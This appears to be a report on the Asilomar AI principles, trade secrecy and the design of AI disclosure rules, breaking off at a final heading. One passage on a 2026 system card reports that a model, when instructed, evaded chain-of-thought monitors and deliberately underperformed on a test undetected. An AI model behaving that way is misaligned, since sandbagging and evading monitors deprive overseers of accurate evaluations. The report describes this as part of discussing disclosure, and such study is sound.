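# The Asilomar transparency principles, corporate secrecy and the design of AI disclosure rules

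## What the Asilomar principles ask for and what companies keep secret

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should develop, use and govern artificial intelligence. Researchers, company founders and scholars agreed on them in January 2017 at a conference in Asilomar, California. Several call for openness about why an AI system caused harm, about software that helps judges decide, and about safety more generally. AI companies hold most of the information this would require, and they keep much of it secret. Some of that secrecy has legal backing, some keeps dangerous knowledge from spreading, and some mainly spares the company trouble. Arguments about AI disclosure therefore tend to be about who should learn what. The information could go to everyone, to a government office that reads a report in confidence, or only to an inspector who may examine a system but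 not reveal what is inside.

### How the principles came about

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology, hosted the meeting. IIIM, a research institute whose director attended, counted 150 participants. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI. Altman now runs OpenAI and Amodei runs its rival Anthropic, so at least two attendees now lead companies whose secrets the principles concern. Scholars of technology and law, such as Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, also attended.

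The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were drafted. The organisers began with published reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, condensed a long list of opinions into a draft, and revised it heavily after surveying the people due to attend. At the conference, small groups discussed the draft, added several principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept only principles that at least 90 percent supported. This high threshold probably explains some of the text's vagueness, since a principle that specified who must disclose what to whom would have been less likely to reach it.

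The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has gathered 5,720 signatures. CalMatters' *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) lists 1,797 of them as coming from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories include Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

On 30 August 2018 the California Legislature adopted a resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), that "expresses its support" for the principles as guiding values and imposes no duty on anyone. No legislator voted against it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a staff analysis of an almost identical resolution five years later. The Assembly passed that second resolution by 74 votes to 0, but the Senate did not pass it.

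The Asilomar principles do not bind companies. The organisers, the Future of Life Institute, spoke of "aspirational goals" in the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) and conceded in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) that the principles create no enforceable rules. This report uses them as a statement of aims that both AI companies and their critics were willing to sign.

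### What the wording requires

Six of the 23 principles bear on disclosure:

- Principle 3, Science-Policy Link, calls for "constructive and healthy exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers".
- Principle 4, Research Culture, calls for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among the researchers and developers of AI.
- Principle 5, Race Avoidance, is that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards".
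- Principle 6, Safety, is that AI systems should be safe and secure for as long as they operate, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible".
- Principle 7, Failure Transparency, reads: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why."
- Principle 8, Judicial Transparency, covers "any involvement by an autonomous system in judicial decision-making" and calls for "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority".

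Principle 7 leaves open who should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. A company that keeps complete logs, investigates its own accident, finds the cause and tells nobody has arguably met the letter of the principle, though the signatories can hardly have intended that. A court, an accident investigator or an insurer could instead determine the cause without having to publish the company's files.

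Under the principle, it should be "possible" to learn why a system caused harm, which depends on what evidence exists. Developers therefore have to start keeping records before any harm occurs, because no disclosure rule can recover a log that was never made. "Why" has at least two levels. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the cause may lie in the training data or in a manager's decision to skip a test, and an investigator needs quite different records for each. The principle applies only when a system "causes harm", so it leaves out near misses, the events that could have caused harm but did not.

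Principle 8 names an audience, the "competent human authority", which might be a judge, an appeal court, a government agency or a court-appointed expert. The principle does not mention the defendant, and it is unclear whether an expert working for the defendant would count as such an authority. The authority audits the explanation, not the software, but an auditor who has only the explanation cannot check that it matches what the program did. So the principle seems to imply some access to the system itself, though only for the auditor.

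Neither principle explicitly requires publication, and critics have faulted them for this. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* (Hibbard, 2017) calls both "much too narrow". *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) uses the history of biotechnology to show the limits of the whole list.

Of the remaining four, principle 4 conflicts most with commercial secrecy, because it calls for transparency among developers, and a company guards its methods from other developers. Principle 5 raises a milder form of the same problem, since teams cannot agree on safety standards without telling each other something about how they test. Under principle 6, a developer can always argue that outside verification is not "feasible" because it would expose secrets. The strength of that argument depends on what counts as a secret and on whether an outsider can check a system without exposing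 one.

### What counts as a trade secret

Under American federal law, a trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that has commercial value because it is secret. "All forms and types" of business, scientific or technical information can qualify under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021). The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) lists secrecy itself as a third requirement, but the substance is much the same.

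The condition about reasonable measures is fairly easy to meet. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act is a model statute for American states, and WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces it with the drafters' comments. According to those comments, courts have accepted steps such as telling employees that a secret exists and limiting access to those who need it, and they do not expect extreme or ruinously expensive precautions. An owner may also share the secret with employees and licensees under controls without losing legal protection, so a company should be able to show it to an AI inspector who owes the same duty of confidence.

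The condition about value is more demanding. The information must be valuable because other people who could profit from it don't know it. Congress made this explicit in 2016, when it replaced "the public" in the federal definition with "another person who can obtain economic value" from the information. The drafters of the model statute gave the example of a method of casting metal that is unknown to the general public but known to every foundry, and so is not a trade secret. By the same reasoning, a safety test that all the large AI developers already run is not a trade secret, however little the public knows about it.

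Trade secret protection is also narrower than a patent's. The law forbids only improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of confidence. Rivals may work out the same thing independently or by taking apart a product they bought honestly, and two companies can each own the same secret. Publishing a trade secret ends its protection, whereas a patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention. American courts treat trade secrets as property, which gives companies a constitutional argument against laws that would force them to publish.

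Much of what an AI company holds can qualify as a trade secret. The clearest case is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* says that weights and unpublished training methods "comfortably satisfy" the federal test, but that it is harder to tell whether the answers a model gives to anyone who queries it do. Written Description (2025), a blog on intellectual property law, adds algorithms, code, training data, the model's architecture and system prompts (standing instructions from the developer to the model), mainly because these are so easy to keep secret.

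The legal scholar Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, defines trade secrets much more broadly, including computing resources, research ideas, business strategy, familiar methods put to a new use, and knowledge of what does not work. The drafters of the model statute had already written in their comments that research proving a process will not work could be of great value to a competitor, who is spared the cost of repeating it. Even the fact that a company is pursuing or has reached a capability can be a trade secret, provided the company guards that fact and would lose its edge if rivals learned it. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would presumably want to know about this first.

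Safety testing can be a corporate secret too. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new and very efficient testing procedure that any competitor could copy from its basic premise. To protect the procedure, the developer might have to withhold all of it, and the public would learn nothing about how the company tests. It is less clear whether test results qualify as secrets. A result that points to a better training method has obvious value to a rival. A failing score alone is more doubtful, because a rival could quote it to customers but could hardly use it to build anything.

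No office examines and registers trade secrets as patent offices do inventions, and as Hattingh points out, a court often confirms their status only when somebody litigates. Until then, a company has good reason to treat anything that might be a trade secret as if it were one. *Private Accountability*, a 2019 law review article that reappeared as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives a similar account of software companies. Most of them assert trade secrecy, even for information that may not qualify, because disclosing their software could end its protection. A company that marks a passage as a trade secret is therefore usually making an untested claim. Companies have made such claims for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and workplace diversity figures.

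### Why companies keep information secret

Companies keep secrets to protect their position against competitors, and trade secret law exists to serve that motive. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) cites training costs in the tens of millions of dollars for a commercial model. Anyone who copies the weights gets that model for free, and a company that shares its exclusive training data gives up the advantage it provides. The exceptions are developers who release their weights as a commercial strategy.

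Security is a separate reason for secrecy, though it often applies to the same files as commercial secrecy. An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. Examples include a detailed account of how a model assisted with a weapon and a plan of the defences around a company's servers. Such a document might have no commercial value. The state bills that Hattingh examined therefore allow redaction (removing protected details before publication) for public safety, national security and cybersecurity, as well as for trade secrets. Stolen weights would be both a commercial and a security loss, since a thief could sell the model or misuse it.

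Companies also keep secrets because they fear lawsuits, fines or bad headlines. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) warns that developers who disclose training data that is private or unfit for release may face "serious legal and ethical risks". Some of that risk comes from rules that protect other people. The data may include personal details, and European data protection law can prevent companies from sharing them. But a company may also be reluctant to disclose its data for a much worse reason, which is that it had no right to use the material, and the two cases look the same from outside.

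Fear of this kind is a motive for secrecy but not, by itself, a legal ground for it. Under the American definition, embarrassment is not enough; the company must show that the information has economic value that depends on others not knowing it. The European Union's lawmakers went further in the recitals of their directive (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), writing that a trade secret presupposes a "legitimate interest" in confidentiality and that protection should not cover cases where disclosure serves the public interest by revealing misconduct or illegal activity. It is hard to prove that a company is withholding a document to avoid embarrassment, because such a document will often also contain something a rival could use, and the company can give that as its only reason.

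The motives are still worth separating, because they lead companies to withhold information from different people. A company worried about competition has to keep information from its rivals, but loses little if a discreet official reads it. A company worried about security has to exclude anyone who might misuse the information or let it leak, which may include a government agency with poorly protected computers. A company worried about liability wants to keep information from regulators, courts and injured people, who are the people with a use for Failure Transparency. An offer of confidential inspection is therefore a rough test of motive. If a company refuses even when the inspector is discreet and the premises are secure, it probably has a motive other than competition.

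### Three ways to disclose

Publishing information makes it available to everyone, including rivals and people with bad intentions, and cannot be undone. The advantage is that any researcher, journalist or injured person can check the company's account and act on it without having to trust a go-between.

With a confidential report, the company gives the information to a named authority, which keeps a copy. Whether the information stays secret then depends on the authority's staff, its computer security and the law on public access to official documents, which can require an agency to release what it holds. The public has to trust that someone competent reads the report.

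With inspection access, an inspector examines the system on site or over a controlled connection and takes away only a conclusion. This exposes the least information, but it also relies most heavily on the inspector's skill and independence, because nobody else sees the evidence.

All three already appear in law. The European Union's directive does not override any rule that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to the public or to public authorities. It also treats disclosure in a statutory audit as lawful, but the auditor's duty of confidence still applies. Lawmakers can also combine them. Three of the four state bills that Hattingh studied would have required developers to publish a redacted version of their safety framework, the document that explains how they test for and limit catastrophic risks. Those bills would also have let the state's attorney general ask for the full text.

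The table applies these modes to the six principles, on the assumption that a developer should not be the only judge of whether it meets them. Without that assumption, a company could satisfy principles 6 and 7 by disclosing nothing. On this reading, only principle 4 requires publication, since researchers can hardly have a culture of transparency if they never see the reports.

| Principle | Secrets it touches | Least disclosure that would satisfy it |
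|---|---|---|
| 3, Science-Policy Link | Capabilities in development, research plans | Confidential report to a named authority |
| 4, Research Culture | Methods, failed experiments | Publication of findings that bear on safety; other methods can stay secret |
| 5, Race Avoidance | Safety tests and their results | Confidential report to a body that all the teams trust |
| 6, Safety | Weights, test results, security measures | Inspection access |
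| 7, Failure Transparency | Logs, training records, internal decisions | Inspection access for an investigator after the harm, and a duty to keep records before it |
| 8, Judicial Transparency | Source code, the data behind a score | An explanation to the court, and inspection access for whoever audits it |

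## The case for telling the public

On a strict reading, only one of the six Asilomar principles on openness requires a company to publish anything. Advocates of publication consider this a fault. They argue that AI systems will affect everyone, so everyone should be able to learn what the systems are for and how they work. Confidential reports and inspections, they say, would leave the public dependent on people it did not choose.

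### Two criticisms of the Asilomar principles

Bill Hibbard, who writes on the safety and ethics of AI, raised this objection within weeks of the conference. The organisers had invited Hibbard to their 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico but not to Asilomar, and Hibbard refused to sign the principles. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) starts from principles 19 and 20, which treat AI as able to transform life on Earth. If they are right, much of what advanced systems do will be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. Principle 7 is little help, because people don't investigate harms they haven't noticed. Hibbard concludes that everyone must know the purpose and means of every advanced system.

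Hibbard's worry about purpose came from advertising. Many internet services are free because clients pay to place persuasive messages in them, and Hibbard expected talking machines that people keep as constant companions to use the same business model. Principle 12 gives people control over the data they generate, but they can hardly use that control well without knowing what the system does with the data. Other principles call for AI to respect human values and a healthy society, but people disagree about both, so somebody has to decide what they mean in practice. Without publication, Hibbard argued, the public has to trust "technology elites" to decide well.

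Hibbard anticipated the objection that publication would teach bad actors to build dangerous systems. Hibbard answered that respectable companies hide bad conduct too, as Volkswagen did with the trade-secret software behind its emissions scandal. Hibbard also cited Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu, who said that better algorithms give a competitor only a brief lead. This second point is much weaker now. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones at about four months, so even a one-year lead would now be enormous.

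Blue and Hogan reach a similar distrust of insiders through the history of biotechnology. The AI conference took its venue and format from a 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where some 140 scientists and a handful of lawyers and journalists discussed recombinant DNA, which involves splicing genetic material from one organism into another. They agreed on rules for containing the new organisms, which became federal funding guidelines a year later, and the field avoided stricter regulation. The scientists had kept to laboratory safety, which they understood. Commercial, ethical and social questions came back in the 1990s controversies over genetically modified food, when assurances about containment no longer satisfied people. At a follow-up meeting 25 years after the original, attended by many of its organisers, participants agreed that the 1975 model was no longer appropriate, partly because commercial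 interests had compromised scientists' claim to govern themselves. Paul Berg, who had led the original effort, later warned that "it will simply be too late" once corporate scientists dominate a field.

Company founders and employees took part in the AI conference from the start, so Berg's warning applies to it with some force. But Blue and Hogan are mainly concerned with who sets the agenda, which publication does not settle. The Future of Life Institute put the principles and the talks online, but outsiders had no say in what the conference discussed. Blue and Hogan want much more than publication, including stronger powers to halt harmful uses of AI. Their history supports publication as a precondition, because outsiders can't contest a decision they have not heard about.

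### How much companies publish

Neither criticism included a measure of what companies keep from the public. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have published one, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It covers developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) describes its aims as encouraging developers to share more and bringing some data to a muddled debate.

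The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about what a developer has disclosed. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 questions about what went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its test results and risks, and 36 cover its use after release. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 89.4 percent, and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its score and could contest it, which raised the average by almost ten points.

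| Edition | Developers scored | Average out of 100 | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public documents that the researchers found |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that the companies wrote |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | Company reports for seven, the researchers' own for six |

The drop in average scores in 2025 reflects several changes. Wan and colleagues kept only nine questions unchanged and made others stricter, so the two years' averages are only loosely comparable. Companies also cooperated less. Researchers contacted 19 developers for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), and 14 provided reports. A year later, only 7 of 23 agreed to do so. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives this as a drop from 74 to 30 percent. Reports that the researchers had to compile themselves scored about half as high as the companies'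 own.

Even so, some companies withdrew information. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. All six companies that appear in every edition lost points in the December 2025 edition, which is still the most recent. Among those six, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a broader annual survey, also records a decline in transparency in 2025.

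Companies disclose least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. On average, they earned 15 percent of the available points in this area, compared with 25 percent on how people use their models and 26 percent on computing power. In 2026, Mozilla examined sixteen notable models with downloadable weights and found that none came with the recipe for its data. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that outsiders lack even a crude estimate of computing power for almost every leading model of the past year.

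IBM scored 95 and received full marks on the questions about what went into its model, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that secrecy is largely a company's own choice, since nothing stopped IBM from disclosing. That seems right for the companies near the bottom but is less convincing for the leading developers. IBM put the cost of its model at only $10 million, and a company with a far more expensive model has more to lose by disclosing as much. The developers whose models probably took the most computing power also disclosed the least about it.

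### What buyers cannot see

One argument for publication treats the lack of information as a failure of the market:

1. Much of what makes a model good or bad for a buyer, such as the data behind it or its results in risk tests, does not show when the buyer tries it out.
2. The developer has this information and the buyer does not.
3. A careful developer's model and a careless developer's model therefore look alike, and buyers cannot reward the careful one.
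4. If both developers publish, buyers can tell them apart, and each developer gains a reason to take more care.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite over-the-counter medicines as a precedent in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. People buy these medicines with confidence because producers must meet quality standards and warn of misuse. The authors expect that if AI companies' safety measures were public and verified, a company that fell short would attract scrutiny, and competition would then raise standards.

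There is some evidence that buyers care about transparency. In the 2025 Index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored on average more than twice as high as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. They earned around five times as many points for disclosing what went into their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds on a model also takes on its risks, and so asks harder questions before it buys. IBM advertises its training data as trustworthy.

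Four companies is a small sample, though, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. One developer declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses. A large customer can get answers privately under a confidentiality agreement, but a monthly subscriber cannot, and the two companies that deal mainly with consumers, Meta and Midjourney, had the lowest average score. The argument is therefore strongest for the buyers who have the least power to demand information and are the least likely to get it unless the law requires it.

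### Faults that the company and its regulator miss

People use general-purpose models in ways that no developer tried in advance, and these uses reveal faults. A developer's own testers are relatively few and work for the company whose product they test, while government agencies have limited staff. Bommasani and colleagues observe that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot a technology's harms. They write that thousands of outsiders are willing to test models, and that these outsiders have a wider range of backgrounds and no commercial tie to the developer. One outsider's finding can also help several companies, since a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) often works on models from different developers.

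Part of the case for telling the public is about access. Many companies' terms of service forbid safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise that companies would not ban or sue people who test in good faith. A published document does not give outsiders permission to run their own tests, but it lets them check the company's tests if it includes the code and prompts.

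Public disclosure also lets outside researchers work on questions that go beyond any one company. Ritchie's example is computing power. If AI is improving mainly because companies use more of it, the time needed to build chip factories, data centres and power grids limits the pace. If the main cause is better methods, progress could be much faster. Outside researchers cannot easily tell which, because their estimates of the computing power used for individual models can be off by a factor of 30, and half the models have no estimate at all. According to Ritchie, companies already work these figures out for regulators. Those reports are confidential, so the researchers cannot use them.

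### Tobacco and oil

Bommasani and colleagues also draw on industries that hid what they knew. Studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society reported a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. Cigarette makers confirmed the harm in their own research, but in public they stressed uncertainty and funded organisations that would call for more studies. "Doubt is our product," one executive explained. The US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later, after the companies had lobbied against anything stronger, the federal government required a single line on each pack saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Lawsuits eventually exposed the companies' internal evidence. A 1998 settlement required the four largest companies to pay the states an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over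 the first 25 years.

The oil industry had good forecasts of its own. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and named melting ice caps and rising seas as possible results. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, while the company called such projections speculative. In 1980 the trade body published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after an engineer had warned its internal task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

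In both cases the companies closest to the product had detailed evidence of its dangers and stood to lose money by admitting them. Outsiders could not tell honest doubt from manufactured doubt, and policy came years late. An advocate of publication concludes that the duty to publish should exist before anyone knows what the research will find, because a company that already has bad news will resist such a duty.

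The parallel with tobacco and oil companies calls for caution. Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies share those companies' motives, and they point out that many AI developers have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. They also chose cases in which concealment did great damage, so their examples are weak evidence of how common concealment is. Independent scientists had published the central facts about smoking while the companies were still denying them, but the public lacked the companies' admission. Publishing the internal research would have made the doubt campaigns very hard to sustain. That is a large benefit, though a narrower one than telling people something new.

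AI companies show a mild form of the same bias. Of the 13 developers in the 2025 Index, 12 published tests of what their models can do, but only 4 tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues' explanation is that capability results help sell a model, while risk results invite lawsuits. This silence is very different from the tobacco companies' deceit, but the incentive behind it is similar.

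### Whether anyone would read it

Most people could do little with a table of risk scores or a figure for the amount of training data. Advocates of publication argue that it still informs the public, and not just a company's rivals, because a few people read the material on behalf of the rest. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the documents in which developers describe their models into trading cards, which a lay reader can use to compare models and see gaps in the reporting. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) condenses a large amount of material into grades that a customer or journalist can use without reading the material itself, and it gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

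AI is also reducing the work of finding and reading information about companies. Wan and colleagues built an AI agent to search for information about the six companies that had not sent reports. On average, for each company, the agent found information the human team had missed on 13 questions and missed information the team had found on 8. Experts still had to remove material that only looked relevant, but the agent ran on a 2025 model, and current models are much better.

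It is less certain that readers can change how companies behave. Every company that the researchers scored in both the first and second editions of the Index released new information between them, and companies disclosed something new on 16.6 questions on average. Companies then became less open in 2025, so public scoring without a legal duty to disclose seems to have worked for about a year.

The reply about expert readers is also open to an objection. If only experts read the documents, a company could show them to experts under a duty of confidence and publish nothing. The natural answer is Hibbard's point about elites, since whoever chose the experts could leave out the awkward ones, whereas anyone can read a published document. That is a good reason to publish a figure such as training compute if releasing it would do little harm, but a much weaker reason to publish something a thief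 or an attacker could use. Companies and their critics disagree about which information is dangerous in this way.

### Full forms with little in them

A company can also answer every question while disclosing almost nothing. The first two editions of the Index gave credit for any clear description of a model's capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". The 2025 edition required a list of the capabilities the developer specifically trained for, and only seven companies supplied one.

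Of the 12 companies that published capability tests, two released the code and prompts that would let an outsider repeat them. None disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a reader cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memory. Eight companies listed the safeguards they had added to their models, but only three published evidence on how well the safeguards worked. Anthropic disclosed nothing on 27 of the 100 questions, each time explaining that the information was proprietary. Some critics call the general problem "transparency washing", meaning a pursuit of disclosure that changes nothing of substance.

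Better questions produce more useful disclosures. When Wan and colleagues gave companies a sample answer for each question in 2025, the replies became more specific and easier to compare. A rule that required numbers, code and prompts would leave less room for empty prose than one that required a "description". Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a precise answer can still be false, and they want independent verification alongside publication because tobacco companies misled people even when good evidence was public. Outsiders can rerun a test if they have the code and the model, but somebody has to inspect the training data to confirm what a company says about it.

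## The case for commercial secrecy

Companies disclose least about how they build their models, and the usual defence of this secrecy is economic. Finding out how to train a good model is expensive, but copying the method costs very little, so a company has less reason to do the research if it expects others to copy what it finds.

Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025), in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, illustrate this with a ride-sharing company that spends millions of dollars on an algorithm to match riders with drivers. An employee could download the algorithm and take it to a competitor. If the company expects that, it may never develop the algorithm, and riders lose a service they would have paid for. On this view, protecting the company's secrets also benefits people who don't care about its profits.

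### What one sentence can be worth

Suppose there are ten possible recipes for training a new kind of model. Only one works, nobody can tell which without trying it, and each trial costs $20 million. A rival that tries them in random order needs 5.5 trials on average, which cost $110 million. If the developer publishes which recipe works, the rival needs only one trial and saves $90 million on average.

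The developer's loss depends on the market. Suppose a single seller would earn $150 million from the model, and two competing sellers would earn $50 million each. A developer that has spent $110 million on the search makes $40 million if it remains the only seller. Once the recipe is public, a rival can spend $20 million to earn $50 million, so it enters, and the developer loses $60 million. A developer that foresees this will not start the search. If the recipe stays secret, the rival would have to spend $110 million to earn $50 million, so it stays out.

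Information about failures is also valuable. If the rival learns that a particular recipe does not work, nine remain, so the average search falls from 5.5 trials to 5 and the rival saves $10 million.

Real recipes are rarely just right or wrong, and rivals also learn by hiring each other's engineers, so one sentence will usually be worth less than it is in the example. Customers in the example face a single seller and its prices, which Buccafusco and colleagues accept in exchange for encouraging innovation. They add that secrecy has a drawback patents do not, because inventors can read a patent and find another way to do the same thing, but hardly anyone can build on a secret.

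### Why patents are a poor substitute

Patents are a poor substitute for secrecy in protecting a developer's training methods and data. American patent law typically requires an invention to have tangible effects, and the courts' ban on patenting abstract ideas excludes many algorithms. Copyright covers the text of a program but not the method behind it, so a competitor can write new code that does the same thing. Much of the customer data a company collects qualifies for neither patent nor copyright protection.

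Even a valid patent would not help much. The patent office typically publishes an application after 18 months, and the owner then has to catch anyone who uses the method without permission. Companies train models inside their own data centres, where outsiders cannot see which method they use. Written Description points out that an algorithm hard enough to discover to count as a trade secret will also be hard to detect in a rival's product. Unlike trade secrets, American patents also require a human inventor.

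Villasenor (2024) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Trade Secrets, and the Challenge of Transparency* that a company can own a trade secret that nobody there understands. Brookings' *Can AI systems create trade secrets that no human is aware of?* (2024) gives the example of a stock-trading system that changes its own methods as it learns. Without trade secret protection, an insider could sell the new method before anyone at the company understood it. To sue, though, the company would have to learn enough about the method to describe it in court. The Failure Transparency principle faces the same difficulty, because a company cannot explain to an investigator a method it does not understand.

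Some scholars doubt the economic case, and one has suggested that trade secret law has no justification at all. Companies would keep secrets without such law, but they would spend more on security, share less with employees and partners, and presumably be more reluctant to let inspectors in.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI once published a good deal about its methods. When it announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, in February 2019, it disclosed the model's size (1.5 billion weights) and the amount of training text (40 gigabytes). It also explained that it had chosen the 8 million web pages behind that text by following links that Reddit users had rated well. It withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code, and in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) it cited concerns about misuse, such as fake news, impersonation and spam.

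OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version, so that people could look for misuse before the next one came out. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI grew more confident because it found little misuse and worked with outside partners. OpenAI published the full model after nine months. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although one partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Other organisations had already released larger models by then, so the weights had probably lost most of their commercial value.

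Four years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power, the make-up of the data and the training method. OpenAI cited the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of such models. One chart in the report shows how well OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. The chart gives computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the prediction worked but not how much computing power GPT-4 took. OpenAI planned to give more details to selected outsiders, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

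Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that the competitive and safety reasons for secrecy were both "self evident", according to the interview text on Downes.ca. He said of the company's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI's Open-Source Policy* reports that competition was the more pressing reason at first, and that Sutskever expected safety to matter more as models became more powerful.

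OpenAI's choices about what to withhold also suggest that its motives had changed. It described how it built GPT-2 but held back the model itself, which makes sense if the worry is misuse. With GPT-4, it sold access to the model but kept its methods secret, as a company worried about competitors would. Safety could still be part of the reason, since publishing the methods would help a careless developer as much as a careful one.

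### What system cards reveal in 2026

The GPT-4 report also set a precedent for openness. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits it with presenting test scores, safety findings and limitations together, a style that influenced the rest of the industry. Developers now publish much of this information in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's data and training in a few general sentences. They mention "diverse datasets", filters that reduce personal information, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that teaches the model to reason before it answers. The safety results are far more specific, and some are unfavourable. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told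 it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol had.

European law requires a separate summary of the training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives sizes only as ranges. For text, OpenAI ticked the highest of three boxes, "more than 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). The company named one public dataset, Common Crawl. In the space for the most relevant domain names, it listed types of site instead, such as patent repositories and government resources.

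Anthropic withholds similar information. The system card for its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models, released in June 2026, is 319 pages long but describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the release, lists the number of parameters, the architecture, the training data and the methods as undisclosed.

Both companies publish a good deal about how their models behave but very little about how they made them. The economic argument supports roughly this division, because a rival can do much more with a model's training methods than with a list of its faults. The argument less clearly justifies withholding so much about the training data. A rival would gain from a detailed breakdown of the data mixture, but a list of the most-used websites seems unlikely to be worth anything near $90 million.

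### Copying a model through its answers

Rivals can learn from a product even when its recipe is secret. In distillation, a copier sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The copier can skip much of the search for a recipe without ever seeing the weights. In the invented example, it would get part of the $90 million saving for the price of the queries.

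Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret* lists distillation among the techniques people use to extract trade secrets from AI systems. Distillation is also an ordinary method that companies use on their own models. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-5.6 and two earlier models to generate training data for Astra. Developers object when a competitor uses their models this way without permission.

Distillation gives developers another reason to withhold details. If someone copying a model this way knew which kinds of task the developer had trained it on and how the developer had graded its answers, they would know what to ask the model and which answers to keep. A description of how the developer detects copying would help them avoid detection.

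Some developers now also restrict what their products will do. Anthropic limits Fable 5's help with building frontier models, such as designing chips or training systems, according to a passage of the model's card quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). It wanted to avoid speeding up "the actors most willing to violate" its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to develop competing models. According to a longer extract in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion, users will not see when these limits apply, although they can see the measures against distillation. An academic who gets a poor answer about training methods therefore can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or its help is being limited. Commercial secrecy thus begins to affect what outsiders can learn about a model's behaviour, which developers had mostly been willing to publish.

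Distillation also weakens the case for secrecy somewhat. If rivals can copy much of a model by training on its answers, keeping its development methods secret protects the company's lead for less time. The legal protection may be weaker too. According to Written Description, a company has arguably not taken reasonable measures to protect information that anyone can extract with simple prompts, though courts give considerable weight to terms of use that forbid it.

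### How far trade secrecy should give way

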